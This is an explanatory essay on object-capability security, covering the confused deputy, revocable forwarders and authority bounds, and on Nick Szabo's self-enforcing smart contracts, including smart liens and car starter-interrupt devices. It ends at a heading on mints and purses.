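# Object-capability security and the case for self-enforcing contracts in place of legal enforcement

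## What is an object capability, and how does it differ from a permission list?

Object-capability security is an approach to computer security in which a program can affect a thing, such as a file, a printer or an account balance, only by holding an unforgeable reference to it. This reference, called an object capability or "capability" for short, both designates the thing and permits its holder to use it. Operating-system researchers worked out the idea in the 1960s for reasons unrelated to law. A contract between strangers ordinarily holds because a court can make the party who breaks it pay, but courts are slow, costly and hard to use across borders. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Nick Szabo, working mainly from cryptography, and Mark Miller, a designer of programming languages, argued that a security mechanism could do part of the court's job in advance by never giving a party the power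 to take the goods without paying.

This kind of arrangement is a smart contract, a program that enforces the terms or makes breach costly. Agoric, the software company where Miller is chief scientist, keeps his papers on smart contracts and access control in one reading list. Access control has to come first, because a smart contract can't bind anyone if one of the parties can bypass it.

### Permission lists and ambient authority

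Most computers use access control lists to decide who may do what. Each resource has a list that pairs identities with the operations they may perform. Levy (1984), in *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, gives the example of a mailbox where Fred and Molly may send messages and Sandy may both send and receive them. When a program tries to take a message out, the operating system identifies whose program it is, looks for that name on the mailbox's list, and allows the request if the name is Sandy's.

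Under a permission list, a program requests access without presenting anything, and the answer depends on whose account it runs under. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises merely by running under someone's identity, without naming the permission it relies on. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door just opens for the right person.

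This is convenient, but it means every program a person starts can do everything that person can do. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the problem with the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game to one file. Yet it runs with all of the player's authority, so a malicious copy could search the player's email for something to sell without breaking any of the system's rules. The paper's remedy is the principle of least authority, which gives each program only the authority its task requires.

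Trimming permission lists will not limit a program to the files it needs for a job, because programs often receive files by name. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program `cp` receives two file names as text. It has to open the files itself, and since the user might have typed any file name, `cp` needs access to every file the user has. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files and passes `cat` two open connections, called file descriptors, which are very nearly capabilities. On a real system `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, but the two descriptors would be enough for this job.

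### From C-lists to object references

The term "capability" dates from 1966. Time-sharing had put many users' programs on one machine, and *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) proposed a way to keep those programs apart while still letting them share. In this design, each computation runs inside a "sphere of protection", which amounts to a list of capabilities called the C-list. Each entry holds a pointer to an object, such as a segment of memory, and a code for the operations it permits, such as R for reading, RW for reading and writing, or X for executing. The program never handles the pointer. To read the object listed in entry 5, it gives the number 5 to the supervisor, the core of the operating system, which follows the pointer in that entry. A program can supply any number, but it can't forge a capability because only the supervisor can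 write in the list.

As Levy points out, a program under an access list can name any object in the system and see whether the request succeeds, whereas a program with a capability list (C-list) can name only objects for which it already holds capabilities.

Two other features of the 1966 design matter for Miller's later work. First, a program could start a subordinate program with an empty C-list and copy in only chosen entries, so the subordinate had no access by default. Second, a user could offer other users a service that ran with its own C-list. Neither the caller nor the service could touch the other's files, except that the service could use the one capability the caller passed in with the request. The two parties could therefore deal with each other without trusting each other, which put them in something like the position of parties to a contract.

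Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* describes the first attempts to build such machines. Students at MIT used a small time-sharing system of this kind, with five typewriters, until the mid-1970s. A group at the University of Chicago began a machine with capabilities in its hardware in 1967. They never finished it, but others copied its main precaution, keeping capabilities and ordinary data in separate registers so that no program could do arithmetic on a capability. Cambridge University was working on a capability computer by 1970, and IBM's System/38 of 1978 was the first major commercial one.

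The idea also applies to object-oriented programming languages, in which objects (bundles of code and private state) hold references to one another and send messages along those references. Miller observed in his doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), that an object-oriented program is already a capability system if the language imposes a few restrictions and otherwise leaves programming as it is. The program must not be able to turn a number into a reference, as C++ allows, look into another object's private state, or communicate through global variables that anyone can change, as Java allows. *The Heart of Spritely* (Lemmer-Webber, Farmer and Sims, 2025) summarizes the rule: "if you don't have it, you can't use it."

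The rule doesn't cover plain data. Any program can produce the number 7, and Miller notes that the same is true of somebody's private key, if the program can work out which number it is. Capabilities control what a program can reach, but they can't remove information it already has.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true story" of an accident that helped make the case for capabilities. Norm Hardy heard of it around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

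Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler write statistics on how people used the language to a file called STAT in SYSX. Customers' programs could not ordinarily write there, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, which also contained BILL, the company's billing records.

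Then a customer who had come across the name BILL entered it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy because it used its own right to write to BILL on behalf of a customer who had no such right. Hardy found that none of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might have good reason to send output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became incorrect when someone else granted the compiler its licence. Tymshare's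 engineers added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between its own licence and the customer's. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen ands and ors.

He concluded that the compiler acted on authority from two parties and had no way to tell which authority it was using. Capabilities keep the two separate. The staff give the compiler a capability to STAT when they install it. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability to the file that should receive it, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. The customer never passes the compiler a file name. A customer could make the compiler destroy the billing records only by supplying a capability to BILL, which the customer doesn't have, so the compiler needs no list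 of forbidden names. UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy*, which shares Hardy's title, describes a Unix version in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open descriptor.

Miller and colleagues were careful to say that capabilities make confusion avoidable, not impossible. A deputy that tries each of its capabilities in turn until one works is as confused as the compiler was. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks and proved that capabilities do not guarantee it. Capabilities stop an attacker who explicitly designates the forbidden resource, but not one who does so implicitly, for instance by feeding the deputy a value that influences which of its rightly held capabilities it uses.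 Rajani and colleagues also found conditions under which capabilities stop every attack of this kind, but judged them too strict for almost any practical program.

### How a program comes to hold a capability

If nobody can forge a reference, we can list every way of getting one. Miller lists four. The objects are pieces of a running program, which the field customarily gives human names, here Alice, Bob and Carol.

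- Initial conditions: Bob already held a reference to Carol when the analysis began.
- Creation: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to Carol in existence.
- Endowment: Alice, holding a reference to Carol, creates Bob and builds that reference into him from the start.
- Introduction: Bob and Carol both exist already, and Alice sends Bob a message that contains a reference to Carol.

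The last of these, introduction, is the one that matters between parties who begin as strangers. Alice, Bob and Carol can be drawn as three dots, with one arrow from Alice to Bob and another from Alice to Carol. Messages can travel only along arrows. Alice sends Bob a message containing a copy of her arrow to Carol, and when it arrives there is a third arrow, from Bob to Carol. Alice can make this introduction only if she holds both original arrows and chooses to send the message. Bob never learns what Alice's code calls Carol, and he doesn't need the name.

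Miller's summary is "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no references between them, they will never gain one, because no object can reach both groups to introduce them. If a single object connects two groups, everything that passes between them depends on how that object behaves. To find the worst that an untrusted program could do, a programmer can start from the references it holds and follow them outward.

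Parties to a contract usually use different computers, with no common supervisor to guard the references. E, the language Miller used, handles this case with a cryptographic protocol. Each machine-like unit, which Miller calls a vat, has a pair of cryptographic keys, and each object it exposes to the outside gets a long random number, called a "Swiss number" after the popular idea of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows its number. To introduce Bob to Carol across the network, Alice's vat sends Bob's vat the fingerprint of the public key of Carol's vat, some hints about where to find that vat on the network, and Carol's Swiss number. Bob's vat finds a candidate and reveals the number only after the candidate proves that it has the matching private key. The fingerprint keeps an impostor from posing as Carol's vat, and the random number keeps anyone from reaching Carol without an introduction.

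The protection is somewhat weaker between machines than within one. A dishonest vat can misuse every reference that any of its objects has received, so it is safer to treat everything on a stranger's computer as one untrusted party.

### Handing over less than everything

A bare capability is all or nothing. When Alice passes Bob a reference to Carol, Bob gets full use of Carol, permanently. Often that is too much. Alice may want Bob to read but not write, or to have access until Friday. The usual solution is to put a small object in between and give Bob that instead. David Redell described the pattern in 1974, and Miller and Shapiro call it a caretaker. A version in pseudocode, with a filter added:

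```
function makeForwarder(target, allowed):
    enabled = true

    forwarder = on any message (verb, arguments):
        if not enabled:           refuse
        if verb not in allowed:   refuse
        return target.verb(arguments)

    switch = on message revoke:
        enabled = false

    return forwarder, switch
```

Alice calls `makeForwarder(carol, {read})` and gets back a forwarder, which she gives to Bob, and a switch, which she keeps. Bob sends `read` to the forwarder just as he would to Carol. The forwarder checks that `enabled` is true and `read` is on its list, then passes the message on and returns the result. If Bob sends `write`, the forwarder rejects it. Passing on a weaker version of a capability in this way is called attenuation. A similar forwarder could keep a running total of payments and reject further ones once the total reached $50. When Alice sends `revoke` to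 the switch, it sets the shared variable `enabled` to false, and Bob's forwarder stops working. If Bob has meanwhile passed the forwarder to a fourth object, Ted, Ted's access ends too, because the forwarder was all Bob had to pass on.

This is an ordinary program that needs no special support from the operating system or the language. Miller and Shapiro argue more broadly that people who build on capabilities can write their own new kinds of access rules as easily as they write new kinds of data. They mention escrow and the trade of exclusive rights as examples that programmers had already written this way.

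The forwarder fails if Carol ever answers a message with a direct reference to herself, because Bob can then bypass it. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge this in a footnote. The forwarder also cuts off only future use, so Bob keeps whatever he has already read.

### Permission and authority

Before the switch is thrown, Bob has no permission to access Carol, because his only arrow is to the forwarder and he has never held one to Carol. He does have the authority to access her, since authority covers everything a program can bring about directly or through others. Revocation reduces Bob's authority but leaves the arrows unchanged.

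Someone can also change a file indirectly without having permission to write to it. If Alice has permission to write to the system's password file and writes whatever Bob asks, Bob can change any password even though he has no such permission himself. An auditor who reads the permissions will wrongly conclude that he can't.

Miller arranges the possible answers to "what might Bob ever be able to do?" in a chain:

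EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA, Bob's eventual authority, is everything he will in fact be able to bring about. Nobody can compute it in general, because it depends on how every program along the way will behave. TA is a bound based on topology alone, found by following all the arrows and assuming that each object on the path will do as much harm as it can. It is safe and easy to compute but too pessimistic, since it assumes the forwarder might hand over its reference to Carol. BA lies between the two. It uses the known behaviour of the few programs whose code the analyst has read, such as the forwarder, and assumes the worst of the rest. If a harmful act lies outside BA, it also lies outside EA, so the analyst can rule it out. Miller lists similar bounds on permission and marks them all unsafe, because they miss what Bob can do through other objects.

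This way of reasoning makes it harder to find out who has access to an object. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert wanted a security officer to be able to get a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. A list of those permitted to reach Carol omits Bob, even though Bob could reach Carol all along through the forwarder. Miller and Shapiro see this as a reason to stop relying on permission lists, and they are right that such a list misleads in any system where one program can act for another. But the officer's question is still reasonable, and answering it in a capability system requires reading code.

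### Three objections

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, disputes three claims that were widely accepted by 2003: that capabilities and access lists are equivalent, that capabilities cannot confine an untrusted program, and that nobody can revoke a capability.

Miller and colleagues answer the claim of equivalence by arguing that the two systems differ in how permissions may change. The claim starts from a table devised by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, with a row for each user and a column for each resource. Each column is an access list and each row is a C-list, so both systems record the same information, but the table shows permissions only at one moment. Under access lists, programs need a separate scheme of names for the resources they want, which made the confused deputy problem possible. Access lists also need names for the subjects, which in practice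 limits subjects to a stable set such as user accounts, whereas in a capability system each running copy of a program can have its own rights.

Rajani and colleagues later proved a version of the point. They defined a tiny programming language and gave it two sets of rules, one for access control and one for capabilities. Both keep a program from writing where policy forbids. Access control allows every step that the capability rules allow, but not the reverse. For example, suppose a program that may write to location A but not to location B stores a reference to B inside A. Access control allows this because the program has not written to B. The capability rules block it because a program may not hold a reference that it may not use. These capability rules check every value against an explicit policy, which is not quite how Miller's unforgeable references work, so the theorem supports his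 conclusion but does not prove it for his model.

The objection about confinement is true of some systems. Earl Boebert illustrated it in 1984 with a military example, in which a program cleared for secrets may read public files but must never write to them. A low-level program holds a capability to write to a public file and copies that capability, as if it were text, into the file. The high-level program reads the file, obtains the capability, and uses it to write secrets where the public can see them. Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject its premise that capabilities can go wherever data can go. Nearly all capability systems keep the two apart, as the Chicago machine did, so no capability can cross a channel that carries only plain data. Systems in which a capability is a secret string of bits remain open to the attack unless their designers take special care, and E's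 Swiss numbers are strings of bits while they travel between machines.

Miller and Shapiro describe how confinement can work. A customer, Cassie, wants to use a calculator program from Max, whom she does not trust with her figures. If she sends them to a service that Max is already running, she cannot tell what it is connected to. So Max sends her only the code, in a sealed package that she can check for references, and she starts the program herself if there are none. The calculator then holds only the references that Cassie gives it. They claim this only for open channels, not for covert ones such as signals hidden in the timing of a program's work.

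The same method lets Cassie set rules for people she does not control. She cannot take away rights a stranger already has, since that would breach his security. But she can create what Miller and Shapiro call an arena, a closed environment with rules she chooses, and set terms for entering it ("Please leave your cellphones at the door"). Anyone who accepts the terms sends in a program to act for him. The arrangement seems similar to a contract, since people choose whether to take part and nobody loses a right.

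Alice can revoke a capability she gives Bob through a forwarder, a method available since 1974, despite the claim that nobody can take a capability back. Bob keeps the capability, but it stops being useful. Alice has to plan ahead, because she cannot revoke a reference that went to Bob without a forwarder. The extra step also adds overhead. The operating systems KeyKOS and EROS reduced it by remembering where chains of forwarders led, but Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, an online discussion among specialists, still listed performance, resource use and resilience as concerns.

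Miller and colleagues blame much of the confusion on the common metaphor of capabilities as keys, which Levy's textbook also uses. Anyone can copy a key and hand it to anyone else, and one key cannot open another. If capabilities worked the same way, the second and third claims would both be correct. The comparison below follows the one Miller and colleagues make.

| | Access lists in practice | Keys | Object capabilities |
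|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a thing bring the authority to use it? | No | No | Yes |
| Must a program choose which authority it is using? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a program create new holders of rights? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a resource itself hold rights, as a forwarder does? | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| Must the giver have access to the receiver? | Unspecified | No | Yes |

Objections to capabilities have persisted despite the replies to them. Pomona College's *Lecture 17* (2026) presents capabilities as rows of Lampson's table and lists revocation and delegation among the disadvantages, each with a question mark, before describing methods for both. It also says that capabilities eliminate confused deputy problems, a stronger claim than Rajani and colleagues' theorem allows. Chip Morningstar, a co-author of Miller's, wrote on Habitat Chronicles (2017) that the word "capabilities"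 itself misleads people, and he attributed some of the resistance to academic tribalism and to engineers' often healthy wariness of novelty. He is an advocate of capabilities, but the errors he complained of are easy to find.

### Capability systems today

In Karp's discussion, Miller named two operating systems that use capabilities: seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and Capsicum, which adds capabilities to Unix. Among processors he named CHERI, a design whose hardware protects references from forgery, and similar work at the chip designer Arm. Intel's 1981 attempt was described in one word, "horror". HardenedJS is a form of JavaScript with the loopholes closed, and Agoric uses it with a network protocol descended from the one in the E programming language. Lemmer-Webber and colleagues describe Goblins, a system for programs spread over many machines, which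 shares a protocol called OCapN with Agoric's software. Miller gave no figures for the use of the designs he named. Looser forms of capability are common. The Pomona lecture's examples are the Unix file descriptor, the token that lets one website act on a user's account at another, and the Google Drive link. The link opens a document for anyone who has it, and because it is a string of characters, its holder can paste it anywhere.

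## How did Nick Szabo argue that contracts could enforce themselves?

Nick Szabo's standard example of a contract that enforces itself was a vending machine. The owner offers a drink at a posted price, the customer accepts by putting in coins, and the machine releases the drink and the change. Neither party has to know or trust the other, which matters because a dollar is too little to go to court over. A locked box protects the coins and cans well enough for the business to make money.

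Szabo added the condition that a vending machine's till should hold less money than it would cost to break into the machine. The lock doesn't have to be perfect, because a thief who must spend $300 to steal $50 will leave the machine alone.

Szabo, a programmer who had worked at DigiCash, an electronic-money company, developed the argument in a series of short texts. Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". The vending machine example first appeared in a longer essay, also called *Smart Contracts* (1996), where he proposed building clauses such as liens into hardware and software so that breaking them becomes expensive. He published the fullest version, *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (1997), in the online journal First Monday, and kept a slightly different text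 under the same title on his own website. Szabo's definition doesn't require a blockchain, a record that many independent computers keep and check, but by 2014, according to Agoric, people were using the term for programs on one.

Szabo thought people had been making contracts enforce themselves for a long time. A parking garage has a barrier that stops drivers leaving without paying. A cinema has one employee sell tickets and another collect them, and a bookkeeper later compares the tickets with the takings, so neither employee can easily steal without the other's help. Szabo wanted to extract the principles of contract law that still applied online and use them as a specification, because the law had taken centuries to develop and he expected that starting again from scratch could take centuries more. In *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1997) called contracts and other formal relationships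 "the blueprint for ideal security".

### The car loan

Szabo worked this out for a car bought on credit. He began with an ordinary anti-theft lock, which lets the car start only if the owner's electronic key answers a challenge correctly. The lock keeps thieves out, but it also keeps out the bank, whose repossession agent can no longer drive the car away if the owner stops paying. So he revised the design in stages:

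1. A lock lets in the owner and keeps everyone else out.
2. A back door lets in the creditor too.
3. The back door opens only after the owner has failed to pay for a certain period.
4. The final electronic payment closes the back door for good.

The first stage alone would leave the bank with no security for its loan, and the second would let it seize the car from someone who had paid on time. By the fourth stage, the lock gives each side roughly the access set out in the loan agreement. Under a lease, the final payment would instead shut out the driver. A programmer could build the back door much like Miller and Shapiro's forwarder, with the payment record controlling the switch, though Szabo wrote about cryptographic keys.

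He called this a smart lien and thought it might be much cheaper and more effective than a repo man. It would need exceptions for hardship and for the way people use cars, since "it would be rude to revoke operation of the car" at 75 miles an hour on the freeway. A loan agreement doesn't need a clause against repossessing a moving car, because no repo man would try, but a program will disable one unless its programmer has ruled that out.

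Lenders soon had a cruder version. Weil's *Auto Controllers* traces starter interrupt devices to the late 1990s. The first ones were small computers wired between a car's ignition and its starter motor, and the borrower had to enter a new code after each payment. A voltage monitor was supposed to make sure the car wasn't moving before the computer switched off the starter. Later models added satellite tracking and a wireless link, so a lender could disable a car at any time. One manufacturer, PassTime, had sold 1.5 million of the devices by 2013.

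In 2012 T. Candice Smith was in the express lane of a Las Vegas freeway when her car shut off. Her lender insisted the device could only prevent a car from starting. Weil leaves the cause open. The device may have been faulty, or an engine in poor condition may have stalled and then failed to restart because the starter was disabled. The lender disabled the car at least four more times and took Smith to court over payments that later investigations showed it had received but not credited to her account.

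Bad records affected other borrowers too. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* that loan servicers had activated these devices in the cars of people who were not past due, because of errors in the servicers' systems. Some borrowers couldn't start their cars. Others heard late-payment beeps every time they started the engine, often for several days.

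The third stage of Szabo's design, a back door that opens only on non-payment, failed here because a device in a car can't detect non-payment. It relies on the lender's records. In practice the borrower gets the second stage, a back door the lender can open, along with a promise not to open it too soon. If the borrower's payment went straight to the lock as an electronic message, the lender's bookkeeping errors would matter less, but the lock still couldn't determine whether the borrower had a good reason not to pay.

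In 2017 Nevada wrote some of the missing exceptions into law. A lender there may not disable a car until the borrower is more than 30 days past due. The lender must also give at least 48 hours' notice and allow two 24-hour overrides for emergencies, according to Auto Remarketing's *New Nevada law greatly impacts GPS & starter interrupt usage*. Consumers cannot waive these protections, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

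Szabo seems to have been right that the device would be effective. "It's amazing how people manage to pay when they know their car won't start", one dealer said. It is less clear whether borrowers benefited. In theory a safer loan should carry a lower interest rate, but Weil, a critic of the practice, cites a legal aid lawyer's testimony that installing the device did not reduce rates.

### Protection before and after a breach

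Szabo called a security measure reactive if it deals with a breach that has begun or happened. Courts are reactive, and so is a video camera that records a breach for use in court. A proactive measure makes a breach impossible or expensive. His 1996 example was a combination lock on a room full of trade secrets.

The 1997 paper adds another proactive method, arranging the deal so that either side can drop out with little loss if the other defaults. Suppose a programmer does $1,000 of work in ten equal parts and the client pays $100 after each one. The programmer can lose at most one part's work, and the client never pays for anything undelivered.

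The same paper lists secured loans under reactive measures, as a way of recovering damage. Szabo's two best-known examples therefore work differently. The vending machine prevents a breach, since a customer who doesn't pay gets no drink. The smart lien can't prevent a missed payment, but it gives the borrower a reason to pay by making recovery quick. Somebody or something still has to decide that a payment is missing.

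Szabo preferred prevention because, he argued, "it is impossible to commit an act of physical violence over the Net". Neither criminals nor police can use physical force through a network, and legal enforcement ultimately depends on the power to arrest and imprison people. He also pointed to the "jurisdictional swamp" of the internet, where the parties to a small deal may live under different legal systems. He therefore concentrated on protections that don't rely on law enforcement, such as cryptography, collateral and reputation.

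The premise is true of messages but not of the people who send them. Police can visit a debtor whose name and address they know, and Szabo warned of the "rubber hose attack", in which someone forces the owner of a secret key to reveal it. His argument is strongest where the parties are anonymous or far apart, or where the sum is too small to sue over. It gets weaker as contracts begin to control physical things, because a lender who immobilizes a car from a phone has used a network to take away somebody's transport, even if that may not be violence.

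In 1996 Szabo wrote that good design could minimize the need for reactive measures but not eliminate it. He also wrote that no wise bank would lend unless it could coerce the borrower or hold enough collateral, with some allowance for the borrower's reputation.

### Three aims in conflict

A well-designed contract, in Szabo's account, has three properties. The first two come from economics.

- **Observability** means that the parties can see whether the other is performing, or can prove their own performance to each other.
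- **Verifiability** means that a party can prove performance or breach to an adjudicator, or that the adjudicator can find it out some other way.
- **Privity** means that people get knowledge of the contract and control over it only as far as its performance requires.

A contract can be observable without being verifiable. For example, a tenant knows that the flat was cold in January, but proving it to a judge in April is harder.

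Szabo took the word "privity" from the common-law rule that outsiders have no say in enforcing a contract and extended it to cover what outsiders may know. He named two stock attackers, Eve, who eavesdrops, and Mallet, who interferes. Privity in this sense is close to least authority, but it applies to the people around a contract instead of to programs. In 1996 he also listed a fourth aim, which was to make contracts enforceable while minimizing the need to enforce them.

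In *Smart Contracts Glossary*, Szabo (1995) says that privity often conflicts with the other two aims. For example, a factory might buy a chemical made by a secret process, at a price that depends on purity. The buyer can't check the purity figures without seeing the supplier's production records, but those records may reveal the process. If the two then have a dispute, an adjudicator and perhaps some expert witnesses will see the records as well. Szabo says that parties commonly give up confidentiality only when there is a dispute.

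Cryptography can ease this conflict. One of Szabo's tools was a log that nobody can rewrite. As the supplier completes each transaction, it publishes a signed hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record that doesn't reveal the record's contents. If an auditor later asks for the record, the supplier must produce one that matches the fingerprint. The supplier can still lie during the transaction, but Szabo argued that most accounting fraud involves altering completed transactions to produce the desired result.

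Another tool was secure multiparty computation, in which several people run a program on their private figures and learn only the output. Say Alice will pay up to $900 for something that Bob will sell for no less than $850. The program outputs that a deal is possible without revealing either price. Szabo found it very exciting that such a program could in principle replace any intermediary whose job can be written as an algorithm. But it was very slow, at one machine instruction per network message, and one party might learn the result before the other.

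Neither tool shows why someone broke a contract. In his 1995 glossary, Szabo defined both observability and verifiability to include distinguishing deliberate breach from honest error. Two years later he conceded that this is difficult in practice, because the difference often lies in a person's unrevealed intent.

### Protocols with and without a third party

A protocol is a sequence of messages between two or more computers. Szabo adapted a classification by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, which sorts protocols by what a third party has to do.

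In a self-enforcing protocol, the two parties, Alice and Bob, deal only with each other. Szabo's example was a New York taxi ride. Alice will pay $100 to arrive on time, but she doesn't trust Bob, the driver, to hurry if she pays first, and he doesn't trust her to pay afterwards. So she tears a $100 bill in two and gives him half. Bob now has a reason to get her there on time. Alice gains nothing by keeping her half, but she gains nothing by handing it over either, so she could still hold out for a discount. The digital version is less simple, because the institution that clears the torn money has to act as a judge and assess proof that the ride took place.

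In a mediated protocol, a third party takes part in the exchange itself. Digital cash, which Szabo had called a fine example of a smart contract in 1994, works this way. In the simplest version, an issuer signs a long random serial number and adds it to a list of valid notes. When Alice pays Bob, he passes the note to the issuer, which checks the signature, finds the number on its list, removes it and gives Bob a new note. If Alice tries to spend the old note again, the issuer won't find its number on the list.

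This issuer can see who paid whom. A blind signature prevents that by letting the issuer sign a number without seeing it, which Szabo compared to stamping an unknown document through carbon paper. Alice chooses the number, and the issuer records only spent numbers. If enough notes are in circulation, the issuer can't tell which was Alice's.

Cash alone doesn't make a seller deliver, however. Szabo suggested using an escrow agent, who holds Alice's payment and Bob's digital goods until both have arrived, then sends the payment to Bob and the goods to Alice. Both sides must trust the agent not to steal what it holds. They can reduce the risk of theft by splitting a secret key among, say, five agents so that at least three must cooperate to use it.

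In an adjudicated protocol, Alice and Bob deal directly but keep evidence, which a third party sees only if they have a dispute. If Alice claims that her goods never came, Bob can produce a receipt bearing her digital signature. Szabo pointed out that this isn't conclusive, because the signature proves only that someone used Alice's key, and keys are easy to copy if their owners don't protect them.

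Much of what Szabo proposed therefore kept third parties but gave them smaller roles. He also limited the kind of agreement he meant to cover. In the First Monday abstract, he promised to secure "many algorithmically specifiable relationships", subject to time, the user interface and the completeness of the specification. He wrote that protocols must be unambiguous and complete, unlike most real contracts. The need for completeness is a major limitation, because most contract disputes arise from something the parties did not foresee or specify, and a self-enforcing contract helps least with those.

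### Comparing the gain with the cost

The vending machine's condition becomes a general rule in the 1997 paper. A rational attacker will compare the expected gain from an attack with the cost of defeating the mechanism:

attack pays if p × G > C

Here G is what the attacker gets if the attack succeeds, p is the chance of success, and C is the cost of trying. The letters are not Szabo's. Suppose a till holds $400 and a thief has an even chance of opening it, so the expected gain is $200. If tools, time and the risk of arrest come to $250, the thief stays away. If the owner lets the till fill up to $800, the expected gain rises to $400 and the attack becomes worthwhile. The owner can deter the thief by buying a better lock or emptying the till more often.

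Szabo stated the comparison backwards in the paper, writing that we can expect a rational attack if its cost is *greater* than its expected benefit. This must be a slip, since he states it correctly in the vending machine passage.

Software makes this calculation harder to get right. A thief has to break into vending machines one at a time, but a flaw in a program may exist in every copy. If it costs $100,000 to find the flaw and each of 1,000 accounts holds $500, no single account is worth attacking, but together they are worth $500,000. Szabo made a similar point about digital watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify who leaked a copy of a picture or document. Once somebody has broken the scheme, breaking it again costs very little.

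The rule also leaves out attackers who don't care about profit. Szabo wanted contracts to withstand careless vandals, but he set aside vandals willing to spend heavily to do harm, such as an army, because they rarely appear in ordinary contracting.

Szabo applied the same reasoning to people who borrow under a pseudonym. A borrower might spend $1,000 worth of effort building a good credit record, wait for a $5,000 limit, spend all of it and disappear. Repeating this under a new name costs another $1,000, so the borrower gains $4,000 each time. Lenders can defend themselves by raising limits slowly and charging new names more, but then honest borrowers pay for the dishonest ones. Szabo called credit one of the basic outstanding problems for smart contracts, because one side performs long before the other. Reputation, liens, garnished wages and the police all help, but they involve third parties,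 and he left open whether any protocol could avoid that.

### Smart fine print

Paper contracts can hide a nasty clause in small type. Szabo saw that a program can go further and do things that a party never sees at all, which he called "smart fine print". His example in 1994 was the grocery till. It didn't tell customers whether the shop was linking their names to their purchases in a database, and the clerks didn't know either. The 1997 paper has a shorter illustration:

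```
if (x == true) {
    printf("x is false");
}
```

What the program displays differs from the data it holds. This undermines observability. It also undermines consent, because a contract is supposed to rest on a "meeting of the minds" and one party has seen only what is on the screen.

Szabo's remedy was better visual metaphors, such as an envelope around an encrypted document or a seal for a digital signature. He praised an early web browser that used such metaphors, but noted that web servers of the time logged people's connections without warning them. Pictures can help people understand an honest program, but they protect much less against a dishonest one, which can display the same envelope. Often the same company writes both the contract and the screen that explains it.

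### Szabo on capabilities

The 1997 paper has a three-sentence section headed "Capabilities", in which Szabo called capability security "a deep and promising area, but beyond the scope of this article" and referred readers to an introduction to the subject. He thought it might simplify the design of many security protocols by letting designers build a wide variety of them on one common cryptographic framework, instead of inventing or modifying a cryptographic protocol for every contracting problem.

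Szabo did not take the idea further there, and the argument that capability-secure programs could serve as contracts comes mainly from Miller. In his conclusion, Szabo cites Miller for the prediction that a "grand merger of law and computer security" would provide the law of the internet.

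## How can a few lines of code act as money or an option contract?

Szabo's designs for digital cash, torn bills and confidential bargaining each required a different cryptographic protocol. Miller, Morningstar and Frantz (2000), in *Capability-based Financial Instruments*, saw this as an obstacle to self-enforcing contracts. People want an endless variety of contracts, but protocols are difficult and expensive to design, so most contracts will never exist if each needs a new protocol.

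Miller and his co-authors compared designing contracts to designing a computer chip. The voltage in a transistor can take any value within a range, and nobody could design a large chip by working out every voltage. Engineers instead build a few standard parts called logic gates, which treat each voltage as on or off, and then design the chip out of gates. Miller and his co-authors proposed capabilities as the standard part for contracts. Specialists design one protocol for passing references safely between machines, such as E's system of keys and Swiss numbers. Programmers can then write a contract as ordinary objects that send each other messages, without doing new cryptography.

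Miller and others created E in 1997 at a company called Electric Communities. The main example in the 2000 paper used E to write an option to buy shares. The option coordinated five parties who did not trust one another. An option requires a means of payment, so this section starts with money.

### Why a capability isn't money

A capability is like cash in that whoever holds it can use it. But if Alice tries to pay Bob by sending him a reference to a valuable object, she keeps her own copy of the reference and can go on using the object or "pay" Carol with it as well. Someone who sells a physical object like a car loses the use of it, and people who want to share one may need a legal arrangement such as a partnership. As Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh (2013) write of computing in *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, "sharing is easy, but exclusivity is hard".

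Bob also can't tell what he has received. He can send messages to the object but can't look inside it, so he has no way to know whether it is worth $10 or nothing. Van Cutsem (2024), in *Capability-based financial instruments*, a talk named after the 2000 paper, compares capabilities with money on four properties:

| Property | What it means | Capability | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | The holder knows that nobody else can use it | No | Yes |
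| Fungible | Any unit is as good as any other | No | Yes |
| Exercisable | It does something besides buying other things | Yes | No |
| Assayable | Someone offered it can check what it is worth | No | Yes |

A capability to a printer is exercisable because its holder can use it to print. It isn't fungible, because it refers to one particular printer. A dollar is fungible but not exercisable.

Miller's solution was to have an issuer, such as a bank, record the money as balances instead of storing it in the references. People hold capabilities that let them move amounts from one balance to another. The resulting claim is an electronic right, or "eright", which people can hold and transfer through software.

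### The mint and the purse

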